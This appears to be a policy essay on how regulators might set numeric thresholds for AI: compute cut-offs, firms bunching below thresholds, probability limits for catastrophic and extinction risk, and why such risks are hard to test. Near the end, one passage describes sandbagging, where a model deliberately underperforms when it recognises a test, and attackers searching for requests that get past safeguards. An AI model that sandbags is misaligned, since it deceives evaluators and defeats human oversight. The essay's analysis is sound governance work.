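*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) argues that experts should investigate the facts and options but not make the decision, because criteria for risk can't be separated from other social values. Successful decisions on controversial subjects usually involve bargaining and compromise, which experts' calculations leave out. In practice, analysts would set out several possible thresholds and their likely effects, the people who would bear the risks and costs would respond, and officials who answer to voters would choose.

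British ministers came fairly close to this when they made their decision about Canvey Island after HSE's study and a discussion in Parliament. The compromise between 70% and 90% behind the four-fifths rule fell much further short, since only the drafters took part. Taking the midpoint rewards whichever side makes the more extreme demand. If the camp that wanted 70% had asked for 50%, the midpoint would have been 70% instead of 80%.

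A negotiated threshold has little authority if the people at risk took no part in the negotiation. For AI, those people may include residents of countries that have no say over the developers. Negotiators also need estimates of what each possible threshold would do, so negotiation works best after another method has produced them.

### Arbitrary within a range

These methods often produce a range rather than a single value. For example, the two bounds that Goodman and colleagues used for export controls allowed any threshold between 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS in 1997. Vermeule's *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2017) defends officials who have to choose without a reason to prefer one option.

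Vermeule distinguishes a first-order reason, which favors one option over the others, from a second-order reason, which favors making some choice. His main example is the flat-tailed horned lizard. American law required the interior secretary to decide whether the species was threatened. Researchers had discredited the old method of estimating its numbers by counting droppings, and a newer method had not yet given reliable results. The secretary found that the lizards were surviving in most of their range, and a court rejected the finding for lack of evidence, although the opposite finding would have had no better evidence. The dissenting judge wrote that the answer was "anybody's guess" and would have deferred to the government.

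Applied to a numeric threshold, the argument runs as follows:

1. The rule needs a number, so that people know in advance whether it covers them.
2. The evidence rules out numbers outside a certain range.
3. Nothing in the evidence favors one number within the range over another.
4. Collecting more evidence would take too long or cost too much.
5. Choosing any number within the range is therefore reasonable.

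Vermeule suggests some signs that officials really are in this position. One is that a critic could reject the opposite choice on the same grounds. Another is that experts can't settle their disagreement. He still wants courts to check that the agency has looked hard enough for evidence.

The main objection is that a seemingly arbitrary choice may hide a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators' definitions of acceptable risk may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which regulators rarely make explicit. Vermeule's own account gives an example, since he thinks agencies may decide for themselves how much weight to give the worst and best cases. *Thin Rationality Review* adds that the Supreme Court has consistently overruled judges who tried to make agencies assume the worst.

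Suppose the regulator of the 100 models knows only that a missed flaw costs between $20 million and $200 million. If it gives the high figure a weight of 10% and the low figure 90%, it will plan for a cost of $38 million and set the threshold at 10^25. If it weights them equally, it will plan for $110 million and set the threshold at 10^24, which doubles the number of models that need reports. No evidence settles the weights, but the choice isn't arbitrary, because it determines whether developers or the public bear the uncertainty.

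Vermeule could reply that some weight has to be chosen, and that assuming the worst is also an arbitrary choice. If courts insist on a first-order reason where none exists, officials will have to invent one, which would hide the value judgment even more. He suggests that courts ask agencies to say plainly when they have no further reasons.

That reply is convincing if officials also disclose the range, the evidence for its upper and lower limits, and who would gain or lose as the number moves within it. It then justifies choosing 10^25 operations over 1.1 × 10^25, since hardly anyone could say who would be better off. It is a much weaker justification for choosing 10^25 over 10^26, because that choice determines which companies have duties, and officials can give reasons for either number.

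### Bunching below the threshold

People also change their behavior to stay on the favorable side of a threshold. Economists call the resulting pile-up of cases "bunching" and have measured it in France, where labor law imposes extra duties on employers with 50 or more workers. These employers must set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, among other duties.

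*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but France has a bulge just below 50 workers and then a sharp drop. About 12% of firms with 49 workers stayed at 49 for two years running, compared with 4% of firms that stayed at 47 and 2% that stayed at 52.

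Above the bulge, the number of firms again declines smoothly with size, but there are fewer firms than the pattern among smaller ones predicts. From the size of this gap, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. They put the total loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. A firm that hires its 50th worker incurs an extra cost of only about a fifth of one average wage, so even a modest jump in costs can produce visible bunching.

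Some of the firms may be larger than they report. *Les entreprises sous-déclarent-elles leur effectif à 49 salariés pour contourner la loi* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a note for the Institut des politiques publiques, found that many firms deliberately report fewer than 50 workers when they have more. Misreporting seems to cost them little, which casts some doubt on the claim that the threshold holds back growth. Garicano and colleagues found a less distinct jump at 50 in a second set of records, but their estimate of the cost changed little because it depends mainly on the gap among larger firms.

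Bunching can grow if a threshold stays fixed while the quantity it applies to rises. *The impact of the frozen VAT registration threshold* (2023), from the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official budget forecaster, estimated that 23,000 businesses were holding their turnover below £85,000 in 2017–18. It projected that 44,000 would do so by 2025–26 if the threshold stayed frozen, and that the lost turnover would rise from £110 million to £350 million. According to Tax Policy Associates, some contractors stop working in February and some plumbers don't take on an apprentice in order to stay below the threshold.

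AI developers could avoid a threshold more easily than small businesses can. A plumber who stays below the VAT threshold gives up income, while a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations instead of 10^25 gives up 1% of its compute and very little capability. Regulators would also find the bunching harder to detect. Economists could see it in France because they had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms, whereas few models are near 10^25 operations.

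### Remedies for bunching

Graded duties make it less costly to cross any one threshold. Suppose a developer would gain $600,000 from a larger training run. It will stay below a single threshold that brings duties costing $1 million, but it will cross one that brings duties costing $250,000. According to Assemblée nationale records, a 2019 French law known as PACTE gave priority to three thresholds, at 11, 50 and 250 workers. However, each additional threshold creates another place where bunching can occur and makes the rules harder to follow.

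PACTE also says that, for many purposes, a firm crosses a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it (France Stratégie, 2025). A growing firm can therefore hire its 50th worker without immediately taking on all the duties that apply at that size. The delay suits employers, which often last for decades, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule about AI models, which are usually obsolete well before five years have passed.

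Anti-avoidance clauses make the law count related activities together. Accountants who would exceed the VAT threshold as one business sometimes trade separately, and a clause that adds up the turnover of businesses under common control removes the advantage of doing so. The equivalent for AI models is to count all the training that contributes to a model, as the EU does, so that a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing one run into several. Such clauses don't affect a developer that stays under the threshold by training a slightly smaller model.

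Review dates make lawmakers decide whether a threshold still serves its purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that every compute threshold come with a way of updating it. Reviews do little to prevent bunching, where businesses cluster just below a threshold. When the British government raised the VAT threshold each year, the bunching moved up with it.

The most direct remedy for developers staying just below a threshold is to let the regulator designate individual cases below it, as the European Commission can with AI models. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations then can't be sure of escaping the duties. Designation makes the rule less predictable, and predictability was a reason for using a number, so the law should list the grounds for designation and let the developer contest it. The regulator also has to know that the model exists, which may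 require a simple registration duty at a much lower threshold.

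## Probability limits for catastrophic AI risk

A risk threshold for AI would limit the probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies had no clear limits of this kind, although every decision to release a model accepts some risk. A company might, for instance, release a model that adds 0.01% to the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon, without having decided that such an increase is acceptable.

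### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity, compares it with the limit, and adds safety measures if the estimate is too high. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues mainly want to use the limit to choose capability thresholds, as follows:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's capabilities to harm.
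3. Find the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
4. Test new models for that capability, and require the safeguards if they have it.

Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people by at most 1 in 10,000. Analysts believe that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI (all these figures are invented).

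| What the model can do | Average chance that an attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of an attack that the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize published research | 1.2 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Work out why an experiment failed | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The same, with safeguards that keep out four groups in five | 1.4 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,500 |

The capability threshold is therefore the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Testers can check for it without knowing how many groups want to carry out an attack, but the analysts needed that number to choose the threshold. If there were 200 groups instead of 20, even the model that only summarizes research would exceed the limit.

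Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for starting from risk. A limit on risk concerns the harm itself, so it can't single out a harmless capability by mistake. It also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units. Without it, a company's threshold for hacking ability might allow 100 times as much risk as its threshold for biological knowledge without anyone noticing. A company that commits to a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Regulators who set a limit can leave companies to find better safeguards, instead of writing today's safeguards into law.

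The main argument against probability limits is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There have been few serious incidents, researchers don't understand why models fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. Developers also can't foresee every use of AI, so regulators would have to specify which harms count. Companies may be tempted to produce low estimates, but regulators could require a separate assessor for each step of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total. Somebody also has to decide how much a life is worth and how much future generations matter.

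Because of the first objection, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company whose estimate exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests. The threshold would then trigger further steps rather than act as a limit, which is sensible when the estimate could be badly wrong.

The number also has to fit the range of harms and the period it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set a threshold of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, such as falling debris. They replaced these with a single threshold of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same in total. A threshold for AI-assisted biological attacks should likewise be stricter than one for all AI catastrophes. A threshold for harm within 12 months suits a company's planning cycle, but a group that uses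 a model to develop a weapon may need several years.

### Proposed limits on extinction risk

The most specific proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. He testified that humanity would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if 1 in 10 million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

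The starting figure is much stricter than the American standard for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. British inspectors did aim for 1 in 10 million, but that target was for a large release of radioactive material. Applied to the American figure, the same reasoning would give a limit on extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

Russell also had to judge how much stricter the limit for extinction should be than the limit for a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many, yet his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times as strict. His figures are best read as a way of saying that the acceptable risk is extremely small, which hardly anyone would dispute.

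His conclusion implies that the present risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. That fits a 10% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over a century, but the risk may be uneven. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, points out that some risks make sense as yearly rates, such as an asteroid strike, while others belong to a single event, such as an invention. If most of the risk comes when somebody first builds a system that can outwit people, nearly all of the 10% falls in a few years, so a yearly average is misleading.

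Economists could instead weigh the risk against AI's benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of extinction a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. This approach can lead to a very lax limit. About 60 million people die each year. If AI halved that number for ten years (a hypothetical benefit), it would prevent 300 million deaths, which equals the expected deaths from a 3.75% chance of killing 8 billion people. A planner who cared only about people now alive, and counted only deaths, might therefore accept a risk of almost 4%. One who also cared about future generations would accept far less.

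*How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that no benefit of that kind can justify the risk, because a society that keeps accepting extinction risks will eventually go extinct. At 1% a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 63%. The post allows two exceptions, because a risk may be worth taking if it reduces a larger threat to human survival, and because some fates may be worse than death. The argument is strong against a risk that recurs every year but weaker against one that people take only once.

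### Estimates of the risk

Most published figures are estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, not limits on how likely it is allowed to be. These estimates became widely known in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the largest survey in the table below, a 2023 survey of AI researchers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign site, quotes estimates by Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The highest figure appears in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

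| Who | Estimate | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe from AI | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | About 3% | AI's share of the risk of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction, or permanent and severe loss of power by humanity | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
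| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die within 10 years of the building of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same period | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI | *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* |

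The highest estimate is about 10,000 times the lowest. Some of that spread comes from different definitions, since Christiano's figure more than doubles when he counts outcomes that people survive. The estimates also depend on who answers. When people at a public event at Harvard answered a question adapted from the researchers' survey, their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers'. People who come to an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. None of these figures comes from a method that would reliably give the same answer if someone else repeated it.

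### What companies and the EU use now

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies mostly base their decisions on capability thresholds. Their safety frameworks tend to cover the same dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, but use the thresholds differently. Meta may withhold a model that crosses a threshold or stop developing it, while Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger safeguards at each higher level of capability.

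These thresholds mostly reflect whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can make them too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have built up its defenses. They can also be too lax because, as Vanschoren notes, a model with modest general abilities may still readily help with a dangerous request. A company that never estimates risk also can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

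The EU's code of practice comes closer to a risk threshold. It is a voluntary way for developers of models with systemic risk to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They can express the result as a range of percentages and euros, or as a word such as "moderate".

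The developer must then define measurable tiers of risk, based on capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also include estimates of risk in the definitions. When it applies the tiers, it must leave a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, testers may have failed to bring out its full abilities, and users may get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' own frameworks often lack such a margin. The developer may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable.

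The code doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm. Each developer chooses its own tiers, justifies them to the EU's AI Office and decides whether its model passes. Two developers could therefore both follow the code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Many developers estimate a model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to a stated baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, because a developer shouldn't be held responsible for every cyberattack. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

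The result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves up with each release, the total risk can grow without any single release appearing dangerous. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1 in 10,000, and a rule allows each new model to add up to another 1 in 10,000 to the risk that existed just before its release. After 20 releases that each add the maximum allowed, the yearly chance is 21 in 10,000.

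Competitors' models cause a further problem. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and releasing either or both would raise the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%. Each company can take the other's release as given and report that its own model adds no risk, even though together they have added two percentage points. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

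European transport regulation avoids this drift by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, so the baseline can't get worse. An AI regulator could get a similar result by fixing the baseline at a particular date. But as AI spreads, it becomes harder to know what the risk would have been without AI.

### Attempts to estimate the probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a method based on the one engineers use for reactors and spacecraft. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to other systems, and think of ways each could lead to harm. They break each scenario into steps and estimate every step's probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. In a simple case:

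P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying three probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0.2% gives 1 in a million. But if each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000. Breaking up a scenario makes the assumptions visible but doesn't remove the uncertainty, and errors in the same direction multiply.

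Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to estimate likelihood in broad bands, most covering a factor of ten, instead of as exact probabilities. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, and a table assigns each combination of likelihood and severity a risk level from 0 to 9. A chance of more than 1 in 10 of killing at least 700 people is rated 7, as is a chance of about 1 in a million of killing at least 500 million. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest well-supported estimate.

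The severity levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. For example, 21 × 34 gives 714, which rounds to 700, and multiplying by 55 gives roughly 40,000. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the starting point so that the results would fall at useful sizes. Choosing levels this way is good enough for sorting scenarios, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit. The likelihood bands also have a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so Russell's stricter limit of 1 in a billion doesn't fit in any of them.

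Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and produced numbers. They modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the expected yearly damage by multiplying four quantities:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

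They first estimated these quantities for a world with little or no use of AI, based on published data and case studies. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty in Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range. A program then drew values at random from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of total damage.

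Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each expert had to make up to 50 estimates, so Murray and colleagues used a language model playing five different experts for the other eight scenarios. With the AI available in late 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow these skilled attackers down or mislead them. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall therefore came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

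In the scenario both groups assessed, the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The two groups nearly agreed on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. The human experts also made some odd judgments. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

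*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also favors Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that can be updated as evidence arrives. It argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are getting close to one. That is a good reason to develop these models further. But estimates for cyberattacks can differ more than tenfold even though attacks happen every day and cause countable damage, so estimates for events that have never happened are likely to be worse.

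### Testing the transfer: scale

Regulators commonly treat a 1 in a million yearly risk of death as low enough for one person. If AI had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would meet that limit, but with 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000 a year.

The expected loss is greater than 8,000 lives if future generations count. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with lives of 80 years, about 100 trillion people have yet to be born. A 1 in a million chance of preventing all those lives is an expected loss of 100 million. People disagree about how much weight to give lives that may never begin, a question that regulators of factories and aircraft never had to consider.

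Limits on accidents that kill many people are a better starting point, but they don't extend to accidents that kill everyone. The British limit, based on Canvey Island, is 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people is about 1 in 800 billion a year. If it falls with the square of the number, the limit is about 1 in 10^20 a year. The choice between these rules depends on how averse the regulator is to large accidents, and it changes the limit by a factor of 10 at 500 deaths and 160 million at 8 billion.

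The American nuclear safety goals let a plant add at most 0.1% to existing risks, and that method transfers to AI better than any of these numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues put the yearly chance of an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. If AI were allowed to add at most 0.1% to that risk, the limit would be between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10 billion a year. This limit at least has a reason behind it, but anyone proposing it would still have to justify the 0.1% and explain why the comparison leaves out nuclear war.

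### Testing the transfer: evidence

A developer would also have to show that its model meets the limit. As with cancer tests on animals, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

A tester can afford to run three million automated tests of a language model, but these measure the failure rate per conversation, while the proposed limits are rates per year. If people have a billion conversations a day with a model that fails in 1 in a million of them, it fails 1,000 times a day. To show by trials alone that the chance of a failure is below 1 in a million per year, a tester would need the equivalent of 3 million years of use at that volume, or about 10^18 conversations.

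The trials also have to resemble real use. A reactor's pumps fail by chance, but an attacker deliberately searches for a request that gets past an AI system's safeguards. A random sample of conversations reveals little about how likely that search is to succeed. If only one request in 10 million works, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

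A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies already consider "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, in their frameworks. If a model can recognize a test, millions of harmless test answers mostly show how it behaves when it detects one.

Aircraft makers make up for the lack of trials by combining data on components. AI developers also lack direct evidence from trials, but Wisakanto and colleagues explain that combining component data doesn't work for current AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways its designers never listed.

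AI companies also largely choose their own criteria, so a company that fears it will exceed a limit can change either the estimate or the limit. In aviation, by contrast, a public authority sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note.

### Replies to these objections

People who want numerical limits can answer some of these objections. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed estimates lets experts see where they disagree. Two people who call a risk "moderate" may have very different risks in mind, but if one estimates that 20 groups want to carry out an attack and the other estimates 200, they know what to investigate next. This argument is convincing, but it supports making estimates more than setting a limit.

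They also point out that nuclear power and other dangerous industries first described their risks in words and only later estimated them in numbers. AI developers could do the same, and they can start collecting data on near misses now. But nuclear engineers could study the same kinds of pumps and valves for decades. AI developers replace their models within months, so what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.

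The strongest reply is that companies already make value judgments about acceptable risk implicitly whenever they develop or release a model, as Koessler and colleagues observe. Declining to name a number doesn't reduce the risk, and it makes the decision harder for outsiders to challenge. This argument justifies requiring companies to state their risk estimates and the risk they are willing to accept, but not treating a low estimate as proof of safety.

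Rough estimates are also more useful for showing that a risk is too high than for showing that it is low enough. The median estimate in the survey of AI researchers was 5%. Spread over a century, that is about 0.05% a year, or 500 times a limit of 1 in a million. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would still exceed the limit. No current method can supply the evidence a developer would need to show that the risk is below the limit.

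If a legislature made 1 in a million a binding limit and put the burden of proof on developers, it would in effect ban any model that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, at least until there are better methods for showing that a risk is that low. Some people want that outcome, but they could argue more openly for a ban.
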